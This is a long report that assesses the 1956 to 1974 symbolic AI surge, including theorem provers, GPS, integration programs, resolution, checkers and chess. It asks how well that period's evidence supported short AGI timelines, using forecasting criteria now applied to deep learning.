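# The symbolic AI surge of 1956–1974 judged by the signals now cited for deep learning

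## The surge of 1956–1974 and what counts as a new AI regime

The symbolic AI surge of 1956–1974 was the first sustained effort to make digital computers think. Programs began to prove theorems, play chess and answer questions in English. The US Defense Department paid for much of the work, and some leading researchers expected machines to match people within a generation, but none did. The period still matters to forecasters because it had quick successes, rising budgets and confident experts, which are among the reasons people now give for expecting human-level AI soon from deep learning, the training of large networks of simulated neurons on data.

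Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, describes a common view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that today's projections should therefore be discounted. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Choosing between these lessons requires examining what the early evidence was and how strong it was.

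Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* adds that the software should cost no more than the human would, and accepts either a single program or a collection of narrower ones working together. Writers before 2000 instead spoke of "human-level" machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good set a higher bar than AGI with the term "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses even the cleverest person.

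An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it is most useful as a set of probabilities by date. In *AI Timelines*, for example, Karnofsky forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He gives it a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. New evidence can shift such probabilities slightly, but a prediction such as "within a generation" can't be adjusted this finely.

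Symbolic AI uses rules written by programmers to manipulate symbols such as logical formulas, words or board positions. The rival connectionist approach trains a network of simulated neurons by adjusting the connections between them. The historian Thomas Haigh notes that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to such networks, a sharp break with earlier waves of enthusiasm. Early AI included both approaches, and Haigh (2023), in *Conjoined Twins*, cites an analysis of citations in which connectionist work was more prominent until the early 1960s.

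### From Dartmouth to 1974

In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. The four researchers who proposed it wanted to "make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They granted that computers might be too slow and small for some of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

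Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with a program already designed. Their Logic Theorist searched for proofs in a branching tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches. Over the next decade they built up AI research at what became Carnegie Mellon University, while John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky founded the group at MIT and McCarthy later started another at Stanford. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined (Haigh 2023, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*).

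The setbacks began in 1966, when a government-sponsored panel issued a damning report on machine translation and American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill advised against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence, and the US Congress barred DARPA, formerly ARPA, from funding research without a direct military use. Popular accounts date a "first AI winter" from 1974, although Haigh disputes that one took place.

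### What a new regime means in a forecast

A new regime is a period in which AI progress differs so much from before that the earlier record is a poor guide to it. People who agree on the facts can still make different forecasts if they disagree about whether a new regime has begun. Davidson's model shows this effect clearly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated it the best of the models it reviewed that forecast from general track record, without judging how close current systems are to the AI being forecast.

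Davidson treats each year of research as an attempt to build AGI that might have succeeded. Every failed year lowers the estimated chance of success in the next, so the forecaster has to decide when to start counting. Davidson calls this date the regime start-time and defines it as a time before which failures are very weak evidence about the chance of success afterward. The natural choice is 1956, when serious work began, which gives 64 failed years by 2020.

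The main alternative is to start counting in 2000, around when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to one estimate of the human brain's. If AGI needs that much power, researchers in the 1960s had no real chance, however good their ideas were, and their failure is not evidence about our chances. Only 20 failed years then count against AGI. This raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from about 9% to 12% if the first year of trying had a 1-in-100 chance of success, and hardly at all if AGI looked much harder than that from the start.

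The choice of start date reflects a disagreement about what holds AI back. If the bottleneck is computing power, the count should start when enough of it became affordable. But if the bottleneck is knowing what to program, as the Dartmouth proposers believed, the 1960s were a fair test and the failures of that decade should count. Davidson's central estimate puts 85% of the weight on 1956 and 15% on 2000. A forecaster can likewise give a new regime some probability without declaring that it has arrived.

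A forecaster in 1970 faced a different version of the problem, because AI had almost no earlier record to discard. Instead, the early programs tempted people to set aside the base rate, which is the probability suggested by similar past efforts before considering the details of the current one. Ambitious research projects usually take a long time, so setting the base rate aside was justified only if the programs of the 1960s were impressive enough to show that AI would be an exception.

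### Six criteria

There is no official list of the signals that mark a new regime. The six described here come from published arguments, and at least one current author relies on each. These authors form a small circle. Davidson and Karnofsky both wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky concedes that discussion of the subject is too insular.

Fast gains across many tasks are the signal that most often changes minds. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes moving from expecting superintelligence to take at least most of a decade to expecting AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, in part because of a few months of progress. Breadth matters as much as speed, because a program that improves quickly at one game may be exploiting something peculiar to that game, while simultaneous gains on unrelated tasks suggest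 a common cause that could extend to the remaining tasks. Patel's evidence comes largely from "verifiable" work, such as mathematics, where one can check whether an answer is right. Extending it to every field needs a separate argument.

A related test is whether a system succeeds outside demonstrations, where users bring problems its builders did not choose. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that current models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that it is naive to look at a system like OpenAI's GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. This test can therefore lengthen a timeline as well as shorten it. It is also highly relevant to the early period, since Haigh describes a series of celebrated programs whose transcripts and anecdotes filled textbooks for generations, although their techniques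 worked only in very specific situations.

If measurements show that AI systems improve by a regular amount as their builders add computing power, a forecaster can extend the trend and estimate when the necessary power will be affordable. Karnofsky relies on such a calculation, called "biological anchors". It uses the usual cost of training AI systems to estimate what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody is likely to pay that much. The result was a roughly even chance that this would happen by 2055. The method needs a scale for performance as well as a record of spending, so it cannot be applied to a series of demonstrations that have no common scale.

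Growth in money, researchers and computing can count as evidence even without such a scale. One version of Davidson's model defines a try at AGI as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years spent on AI so far, or in the computing power used for the largest system, instead of as a calendar year. A fast-growing field then makes many tries in a year, which raises its chance of success in that year. This method favors very young fields, such as AI in the 1960s, because doubling the accumulated work of a few dozen people counts as much as doubling the work of many thousands.

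Karnofsky supports his case with a survey of AI researchers, whose answers implied about a 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060, though he sees signs that they had not thought very hard about the question. In his view, building AI systems and forecasting them are separate skills, and leaving the forecast to the builders would be like asking oil or solar companies to predict climate change. Surveys also average the answers of people who may have learned their expectations from one another.

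The sixth criterion is practical use and revenue. Todd checks forecasts against sales, among other things. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two firms had passed that figure by July. Revenue is harder to stage than a demonstration, because customers who get nothing useful can stop paying. It is still an imperfect guide to AGI, since a narrow product can sell well. Haigh suggests that the lack of technologies with clear commercial potential was perhaps the most important reason early AI depended so heavily on a few government sponsors.

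These signals are not independent. Confident experts attract money, which pays for the staff and machines that produce the next demonstrations. Haigh writes that the health of early AI depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. A forecaster who treated confidence, budgets and demonstrations as three separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence more than once. Enthusiasm alone is much less likely to produce a measured trend, or a program that works on problems its builders did not pick.

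### The 1970 forecaster

To judge the early evidence fairly, this report takes the viewpoint of the 1970 forecaster, an imagined well-informed person who relies only on what was public by the end of 1970. By then the field was 14 years old, and its founders had published some of their boldest predictions. The case against them was also public, in a long critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1965 and in the translation report a year later.

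Evidence from 1971 to 1974 belongs to the history of the surge, but the 1970 forecaster could not have used it. Several of the best-known signs of trouble appeared in those years. Lighthill's report and the new limits on ARPA both date from 1973, and the earliest known survey of experts on human-level machines dates from 1972. A forecaster given this evidence would seem wiser than anyone could have been in 1970.

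Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think that it was inevitable and that those involved should have seen it coming. It also distorts memory, so people whose predictions failed come to remember having been right.

*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) proposes judging a prediction as originally written, against the knowledge of the time. It finds that the Dartmouth proposal holds up rather well by this standard. The proposal's four signatories had long experience of turning complex problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that had previously required skilled people, and nobody had good reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

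A critic in 1955 could still have objected that formal logic had perhaps succeeded only on the easy cases. The critic might have added that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone hoping to build AI on such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's activity was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the plan needed more humility and caveats, but that nobody at the time had solid grounds for calling it unfeasible.

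Even a careful reader can only partly undo hindsight. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's critique half a century later, found it impressive, and guessed that it would have been persuasive at the time. But he admits he cannot know what it is like to read it without knowing what happened next. In the 1960s he might have deferred to the computer scientists who dismissed it, or never have read a philosopher's attack on them.

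Three questions about the surge therefore need separate answers: whether the signals were present, whether they justified a shorter AGI timeline, and whether the forecasts came true. A signal can be present and still justify little change in the timeline. For example, if a program that proves textbook theorems is about as likely to appear when AGI is 20 years away as when it is 100 years away, its appearance should hardly change the forecast.

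A failed forecast also does not show that the reasoning behind it was bad. If someone in 1970 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 1990, its absence in 1990 was the outcome they thought most likely. The founders who confidently named a date are in a weaker position, but the missed date does not show whether they were wrong to take the signals seriously at all or only wrong to treat them as near-proof.

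## Theorem provers and problem solvers

Some of the first programs to attract wide attention worked in logic and mathematics, where people need training to find an answer but a machine can check one. Whether these programs justified a shorter AGI timeline depends on how they found their answers and how much of the work their programmers had already done.

### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon described the design in June 1956 in *The Logic Theory Machine*, which specifies the system but does not report how it ran on a computer. *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving* (O'Leary, 1991) describes it as the first published example of automated theorem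 proving. The logician Martin Davis had written a program to prove theorems about addition in 1954, but did not publish the results.

The theorems belonged to propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and the words "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. Combining axioms until that theorem turned up would have produced a vast number of irrelevant theorems on the way. The program looked through the axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "A implies B" in which B matched the goal. Proving A would then be enough, so A became the new goal. To prove that A implies C, it could also look for a known theorem that A implies B and then try to prove that B implies C.

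The proof of Theorem 2.45 of *Principia* illustrates the method. The theorem states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. An earlier theorem states that if A implies B, then the falsity of B implies the falsity of A. The second half of that earlier theorem matches the goal when A is p and B is "p or q". It remains to prove that p implies "p or q", which is another earlier theorem. Reversing these steps gives the finished proof.

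Most goals match several known theorems, and each match can create another goal. The program pruned this search with simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. One was to skip known theorems that differed from the goal in features such as the number of distinct variables.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38 (*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*, 1957). It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14, though the researchers knew that one theorem was beyond its methods and believed that another was. Proving theorem 2.45 took 12 minutes. The program gave up after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which is only the rule that the grouping of three statements joined by "or" makes no difference.

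A popular history, *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, adds that the Logic Theorist found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, and that it could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician. The 1957 paper does not mention the new proof. Even if the story is true, a better proof of a known theorem is a much smaller achievement than the important new theorem that Simon and Newell soon predicted. The comparison with a talented mathematician is hard to reconcile with the program's failure on theorem 2.31.

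### Wang's faster program

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three theorem-proving programs at IBM. The first dealt with the same part of logic as the Logic Theorist but used a decision procedure, a method guaranteed to end with a correct yes or no. Wang reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that it proved all of the roughly 220 propositional theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. Reading the cards and printing the proofs took most of that time, and the calculation took less than three minutes.

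Wang's program puts statements on either side of an arrow. The line is true if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one thing on the right is true. Each rule removes one logical connective, such as "not" or "or", and leaves one or two simpler lines. A statement that begins with "not", for example, loses the "not" and moves to the other side of the arrow. With ~ for "not" and v for "or", the proof of theorem 2.45 has four lines:

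1. ~(P v Q) → ~P
2. → ~P, P v Q
3. P → P v Q
4. P → P, Q

The last line contains no connectives and has P on both sides, so it must be true, and the theorem follows. Every step shortens the problem, so the process has to stop. If a final line has no letter on both sides, the program has found a case in which the original statement is false. The Logic Theorist had no such way to recognise a non-theorem and could only run out of things to try.

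Wang's program proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds and theorem 2.31 in about six. It proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's test theorems in under five minutes, or under half a minute excluding time spent reading and printing. The computers may explain some of the difference in speed, since Wang used an IBM 704 and the Logic Theorist ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC. But a faster computer does not explain why Wang's program was guaranteed to succeed and the Logic Theorist was not.

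Wang acknowledged that the comparison might seem unfair because the approaches were so different. Newell, Shaw and Simon were interested in heuristics like those people use, and would have learned little about human thought from a quick mechanical method. They had also rejected truth tables, the standard way to test such statements, because a table is not a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. They estimated that automatic methods that do produce proofs would need thousands of years for theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm, when a better one needed less than a quarter of a second of computing.

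This exchange greatly weakens the Logic Theorist as evidence that general machine reasoning was near. The part of *Principia* used in the test had a complete mechanical solution, although the book was famous and forbidding. Wang was surprised to find the next five chapters nearly as easy. They use predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some". Predicate logic as a whole has no decision procedure, but every theorem in those chapters fell within one simple class that does. Wang's third program at first proved 139 of the 158 theorems there. By November 1959 an improved version proved all 158 in about four minutes.

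Someone watching only the scores would have seen very fast progress, from 38 of 52 theorems to nearly 400 theorems in under three years. The improvement came mainly because Wang, a logician, chose a better method, drawing on work by Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen from around 1930. The progress in proving theorems was real, and it lasted. When somebody asked in 2011 whether anyone had checked *Principia* by computer, the computer scientist Stephen Cook pointed to Wang's program (Cook (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*). But there was no reason to expect the literature of other fields to contain an equally good method.

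The programs also depended on people to prepare the problems. In July 1960, The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that a computer had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code. A better input system could have reduced this clerical work. Choosing which theorems were worth proving was a deeper problem. Wang's second program generated statements and tried to keep only the interesting theorems, using a few crude tests for triviality. It formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems. After a few hours it had stored so many that Wang did not try to analyse them.

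Wang nevertheless thought machines could prove difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future", and that before then they could fill in the gaps in textbook proofs and check new results. He based this on machines' capacity for persistent, detailed work, and called the approach "buying originality with plodding".

### The General Problem Solver

A method that works only in logic is weak evidence of progress toward AGI, so Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to separate the method from the subject, starting work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes it as an attempt at a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area when given knowledge about that area. The program mainly used means-ends analysis, comparing the current situation with the goal, picking out a difference and looking for an action likely to reduce it.

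In one small puzzle, for example, a monkey is in one corner of a room, a box is in another, and bananas hang from the middle of the ceiling, too high to reach from the floor. The programmer supplies the possible actions, the conditions for each, and a table linking every difference to an action that might remove it.

| Difference | Action | Condition for the action |
|---|---|---|
| The monkey does not have the bananas | Grab the bananas | The monkey is on the box, under the bananas |
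| The box is in the wrong place | Push the box | The monkey is beside the box |
| The monkey is in the wrong place | Walk | The monkey is on the floor |
| The monkey is not on the box | Climb the box | The monkey is beside the box |

GPS first finds that the monkey lacks the bananas, and the table lists grabbing as the action to try. The monkey can't grab them because the box is in the wrong place, so moving the box becomes a subgoal. The table lists pushing for this, but the monkey is not beside the box. Getting there becomes another subgoal, which the monkey can achieve immediately by walking. GPS then returns to the unfinished subgoals in turn, and the monkey pushes the box to the middle of the room, climbs it and grabs the bananas.

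The same routine can work on a completely different problem if someone supplies a different table. This was an advance on the Logic Theorist, whose methods were specific to logic. But the person who prepared the problem still had to do much of the difficult work. In the table above, that person had already identified the box as useful for reaching the bananas and left out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls.

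GPS spread slowly to new tasks. The version Newell (1963) documented in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* had only two tasks, logic and the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The form in which a person had to describe a problem to the program became its own research topic, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*.

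Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, applied the program to eleven tasks. Seven were puzzles: the monkey and the bananas, missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with jugs, a father and sons crossing a river, turning over three coins, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were symbolic integration, a proof in predicate logic, parsing a sentence, and continuing a series of letters. The Königsberg problem asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, so GPS could not find one.

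GPS's eleven tasks were an impressive range for one program of the 1960s and are the best evidence of breadth from this line of work. But the tasks were small, and a specialist program could do far better on the serious ones. For each task, a person had to define the objects, actions and differences, and rank the differences by difficulty. GPS did not learn from one task how to prepare for the next, so another task would have needed the same kind of preparation.

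### Geometry and calculus

Other researchers worked on single subjects in more depth. At IBM, Herbert Gelernter led work on a program for school geometry. It had about 20,000 instructions and proved its first theorem in early spring 1959. By May 1960 it had solved many problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations, according to *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (1960).

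Gelernter's program worked backwards, as the Logic Theorist did, but it also used a diagram. To show that two line segments are equal, it might try to show that they are matching sides of congruent triangles. A figure usually contains many pairs of triangles, and most of them are not congruent, so the program measured the diagram and dropped any subgoal that was plainly false there. It used the diagram only to rule out subgoals, not to prove them, because two lengths might be equal in one drawing by accident. People use figures in much the same way, which made the technique more promising than brute search. However, a person supplied the diagram as a list of coordinates, and logic and calculus have no such figure.

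James Slagle's SAINT, a doctoral project at MIT in 1961, solved integration problems from first-year calculus. It first checked whether an expression matched a standard form with a known answer. If not, it made changes that nearly always help, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into parts. It tried riskier steps only after that. For example, it could substitute u for x² in the integral of x·exp(x²), which turns the problem into half the integral of exp(u), a standard form. When several substitutions were possible, SAINT estimated which resulting problem was simplest and tried that one first. Slagle tested it on 86 problems, 54 of them from MIT final examinations, and it solved 84.

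SAINT's score was better evidence than a single demonstration, because Slagle did not write the examination questions. But the program received only integration problems, already typed as formulas. A student taking the same examination also had to read the instructions, recognise which parts called for integration and answer the other questions.

Joel Moses took over the subject at MIT and finished a successor called SIN in 1967. SIN solved most of SAINT's problems in less than a second each and could handle integrals about as hard as those in large reference tables. It relied much less on search: after trying a quick general method, it classified the integral and applied a technique suited to that type. Moses had improved the program by putting more mathematics into it. Soon afterwards the mathematician Robert Risch published a procedure for deciding whether a broad class of functions can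 be integrated in terms of familiar ones, so work on calculus was moving from heuristic search towards exact methods, as work on logic had before it.

Moses's work also contributed to Macsyma, a computer system for algebra and calculus that MIT began developing in 1968 and that scientists and engineers later used in their work. Symbolic mathematics therefore comes closer than the puzzles to meeting the test of success outside demonstrations. But making a program better at integration improves its performance only in mathematics.

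A speaker interviewed by Web of Stories recalled that Moses had needed a couple of months to understand Slagle's ten pages of code because the programming language was so compact. The same speaker found it odd that the field had progressed from calculus, which was then a college subject, to high-school algebra and then to more elementary material, although people find the later subjects easier. A forecaster who took calculus as a sign that a machine had passed the high-school level and was nearing the graduate level would have wrongly assumed that difficulty for machines follows the same order as difficulty for people.

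### Resolution

In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference that could be applied to any subject described in predicate logic. GPS, by contrast, needed a new table of actions for each subject. Resolution was well suited to a computer because it replaced the many rules in logic textbooks with one.

To prove a statement by resolution, a program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose a program knows that every whale is a mammal and that Moby is a whale, and has to prove that Moby is a mammal. A programmer writes the two facts and the denial of the conclusion as three clauses, in which x can stand for anything:

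1. x is not a whale, or x is a mammal.
2. Moby is a whale.
3. Moby is not a mammal.

Resolution takes two clauses that contain opposite claims, cancels those claims and joins what is left. The first clause contains "x is a mammal" and the third contains "Moby is not a mammal", which are opposites if x is Moby. Cancelling them leaves "Moby is not a whale", which cancels against the second clause and leaves an empty clause. This means that the three clauses cannot all be true, so if the first two are true, Moby must be a mammal.

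The step in which x becomes Moby is called unification. It finds the least specific substitution that makes two expressions match, so the program does not have to try every possible name. Robinson proved that resolution is complete for refutation, meaning that it can derive the empty clause from any contradictory set of clauses in a finite number of steps. If the clauses are consistent, the program may run forever.

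This guarantee applied to any subject that could be stated in predicate logic, including ordinary facts as well as mathematics. It was probably the strongest theoretical reason in the 1960s to hope for a general reasoning machine. But it set no useful limit on how long a proof would take to find. With 1,000 clauses, the first round has about half a million pairs to check, and although most do not match, each match adds a clause to the next round. Researchers quickly proposed restrictions, such as the 1965 set-of-support strategy, which ignores inferences unconnected to the denied conclusion. These restrictions shortened searches but did not remove the underlying growth. Someone also had to write the clauses, and the program could not use a statement that nobody had thought to include.

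### The combinatorial explosion

The growth that hampered resolution affects search in general. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100 paths of two steps, 100,000 paths of five steps and 10 billion paths of ten steps. This growth in the number of paths is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer that checks 1,000 paths a second needs under two minutes for the five-step problem and almost four months for the ten-step one. A computer ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time.

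Heuristics can help far more than a faster machine. If good rules of thumb reduce the choices at each step from ten to three, a ten-step problem has only 59,049 paths. But the number of paths still grows exponentially, reaching about 3.5 billion at twenty steps. A program could do very well on textbook exercises and fail on problems only two or three times as long, and a demonstration on short problems would not reveal this.

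Researchers had published a good deal about this limit by 1970. Newell, Shaw and Simon made it a central argument for heuristics in 1957, when they estimated that a systematic search for one short proof would take thousands of years. In 1960, Wang reported that his own program needed about 16,000 lines to prove a formula with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", because each occurrence split the problem in two and could double the work. The program could reach the answer in less than 30 minutes without printing the proof, but printing it all would have taken about five hours.

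Wang's example also shows that the size of a search can depend on the method. The formula contains three distinct letters, so its truth table has only eight rows. But the table doubles in size with each additional letter, which makes the method impractical for formulas with many letters. An optimist in 1970 could reasonably have hoped that researchers would keep finding better descriptions of problems, as Wang had done for *Principia*. A pessimist could have answered that each of these descriptions worked only for its own subject. Logicians had also known since 1936 that no decision procedure exists for predicate logic as a whole, which set a proven limit on such progress in at least that field.

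Outside AI, mathematicians were already asking which problems can be solved efficiently. In 1965 Jack Edmonds distinguished efficient algorithms, whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, from those whose running time grows exponentially. Two years later he conjectured that no efficient algorithm exists for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The 1970 forecaster could therefore have known that clever programming might never make some searches practical, but not how many of AI's own problems required such searches.

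Evidence on that point came in 1971, when Cook, Wang's former doctoral student, showed that a fast method (in Edmonds's sense) for testing propositional formulas would give fast methods for all problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The hardest of these problems are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would work for all. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, nevertheless says this research dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs, because AI researchers found problems in planning, learning, reasoning and game playing that were NP-complete or harder. Lighthill made the combinatorial explosion a main part of his case against AI in 1973.

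### Speed, breadth and preparation by hand

Within about five years of the Logic Theorist's design, programs were proving hundreds of theorems in logic, solving school geometry problems and passing the integration part of a calculus examination. Nothing like this had existed before 1956, and a forecaster was right to take it as evidence that machines could do some work that people had considered intellectual.

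The breadth of these successes is less convincing. Logic, geometry and calculus have much in common for a programmer, even if they look like separate fields to a student. Each has a compact notation, a fixed set of legal steps and a clear test of success. Progress on all three was evidence that programs could handle other tasks with these features, but much weaker evidence that they could understand a conversation or run a business. The programs shared some general ideas, such as working backwards and breaking goals into subgoals, but they could not share competence, so SAINT's skill at integration was of no use to Gelernter's program.

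Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the field as advancing largely by taking on one task after another, first with crude programs and then with gradual refinements. The number of remaining tasks and the labour each one requires therefore matter a great deal. GPS offers the most direct measure, because it was supposed to reduce that labour. It went from two tasks in 1963 to eleven in 1969, most of them small puzzles, and people prepared every one by hand.

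## Checkers and chess programs

Games are the one area in which the 1970 forecaster could have drawn a trend line. A program could play the same opponents as a person under the same rules, and in chess it could earn a rating on the same list. Theorem provers and problem solvers had no common scale of performance, so nobody could plot their progress towards human ability.

Most game programs choose a move by a procedure called minimax. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for a few moves. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it stops and scores each position it has reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead from features such as the number of pieces. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to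 a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to +2 or +1. The program chooses the second move because its worst score is +1, compared with −3 for the first.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted a program that would improve its own evaluation function. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules left him freer to concentrate on learning.

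His evaluation function was a weighted sum. It measured the two sides on features such as mobility, multiplied each difference by a weight, and added up the results. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces himself, because otherwise the program would have had no goal. (With the sign reversed, it would have learned to give its pieces away.)

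The program had to find the other weights without a teacher. Samuel relied on the fact that a score found by looking several moves ahead is usually more reliable than a score for the current position, because it involves less guesswork. At each turn, the program compared its score for the board at its previous move with the score it now found by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight, or less if the new score was lower. The program recorded how well each feature agreed with these corrections over time, set the weights from that record, and replaced features that repeatedly ranked last.

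One copy of the program, called Alpha, learned in this way while playing against a copy called Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. After three failures, it set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached a dead end. In a series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely poorly for the first seven. By the end, people described it as a better-than-average player, though it still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one.

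Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. Users of the General Problem Solver, by contrast, had to rank the important differences by hand, though Samuel still had to supply the list of features. He distinguished his method from training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought should eventually produce general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use. His own method already worked, but it required new programming for every new application.

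By his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel had made the search far more efficient with alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that one side could have avoided by choosing a better move earlier. With eight moves available at each turn, searching ten moves ahead means examining about a billion positions, which Samuel estimated would take more than 1,000 hours. Pruning cuts this to about 66,000 positions and five minutes if the program examines the best moves first, and it never changes the move chosen. The reduction in real games was smaller but still often a factor of a thousand.

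Samuel also trained the program's evaluation to favour the moves masters had made in about 250,000 positions from their games. The old weighted sum learned to rank the master's move above about 63% of the alternatives. A new method, which used tables to score combinations of features, reached 74%. But Samuel said that getting the program to invent its own features was as far off as it had been in 1959. The program still could not beat the best players.

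### The game against Nealey

The public had a higher opinion of the program, mostly because it beat Robert Nealey in one game in 1962. IBM described Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, disputes both claims. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, no recognised master had ever won it, and he had not played in the leading national events.

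The game was poor. Schaeffer analysed it with Chinook, his own much stronger program, and found that it was level until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let the machine get a king. Samuel's program later lost its advantage with a move that Samuel had annotated as a master stroke, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a six-game rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

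The program did worse against leading players. Samuel recorded a 1965 match in which the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four postal games and drew one hurried game over the board. Schaeffer describes a 1966 event at which the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. These may have been separate occasions or conflicting memories of one, but the program did not win a game in either account.

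A careful forecaster could have found Samuel's admission in a footnote of the 1967 paper. Many people missed it, and the belief that checkers was solved lasted for decades. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his checkers project, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer's program, Chinook, became world champion only in 1994, when the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from their match because of ill health after six draws.

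### Chess ratings from 1957 to 1974

Chess gave a more reliable measure because tournament players had numerical ratings, which went up or down according to their results and the strength of their opponents. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against them. Krakauer describes American players rated 1200 to 1399 (Class D) as strong social players, those rated 1400 to 1599 (Class C) as average tournament players, and those rated 1800 to 1999 (Class A) as top amateurs. Master ratings start at 2200.

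Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 was probably the first to play complete games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives it a rating of about 800, the level of a beginner, based on an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Hans Berliner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on computer chess, similarly wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) that programs of the late 1950s could at best beat beginners.

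Richard Greenblatt, a programmer and good chess player at MIT, made the next advance with Mac Hack VI, which included about fifty rules of thumb for choosing moves. In January 1967 it entered its first tournament against humans, drawing one game and losing four. A magazine report reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2017) put its provisional rating at 1239 and described some pretty combinations, a very weak endgame and "extremely erratic" play overall.

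Mac Hack soon improved, though sources disagree on how much. Berliner later put its rating at about 1440. Greenblatt, quoted by ChessBase, believed the official figure was 1523 and recalled a win against a player rated 1720. Either figure makes Mac Hack an average tournament player. Its tournament results were stronger evidence than the Nealey game, because the program played many games and tournament organisers paired it with opponents who had come to win.

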